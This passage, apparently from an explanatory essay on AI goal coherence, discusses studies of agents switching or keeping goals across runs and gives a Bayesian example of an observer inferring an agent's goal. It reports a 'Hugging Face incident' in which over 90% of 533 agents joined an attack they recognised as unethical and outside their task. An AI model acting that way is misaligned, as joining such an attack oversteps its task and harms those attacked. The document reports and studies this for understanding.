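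Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced systems will more often fail unpredictably than consistently pursue a wrong goal. The Hugging Face incident looks like an exception, since over 90% of the 533 agents already active in the group quickly joined the attack. However, those agents were communicating, so they don't count as 533 independent attempts. The earlier experiments used tasks with a known right answer, so they don't show how often a model would settle on a goal of its own.

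A model can use varied methods and still have a goal. Hägele and colleagues mostly avoided counting such variation as error by scoring results, such as which tests a program passed, rather than the steps that produced them.

### Efficient in one run, inconsistent across runs

A system can pursue a goal efficiently from start to finish and pursue a different one the next time. Menon and colleagues saw something close to this when they switched an agent's instructions from a profit goal to an emissions goal partway through. Agents almost always followed one goal or the other completely. GPT and Gemini models switched to the new goal, while Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed with the old one.

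An agent that switches goals when instructed can be coherent, because it may have a stable preference for following its current instructions. It would be incoherent if it switched between profit and emissions only because the instructions listed them in a different order.

Suppose an agent does this, and pursues profit in 70% of runs. In either case, 90% of its purchases fit its current goal. An observer who can't see the instructions should be 70% sure of profit at the start. Two purchases of profitable, high-emission shares raise this to 99.5%:

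(0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9) ÷ (0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.1) ≈ 0.995

The observer can now predict most of the remaining purchases, and perhaps what the agent will do if one of those shares becomes unavailable. When the next run begins, the observer's estimate goes back to 70%. Efficient behaviour within a run makes the rest of that run predictable, even if the agent's preferences are inconsistent across runs.

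If a model has coherent preferences, such as always ranking profit above emissions, an observer can predict which it will choose in the next run, but not whether it will find another way when its first plan fails. Singh and colleagues' results show how much models differ in their ability to find another way.

An agent's behaviour is harder to predict when its goal conflicts with other considerations, as it did in the Hugging Face attack. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined it anyway. A stated preference for staying within the task would have been a poor guide to their behaviour.
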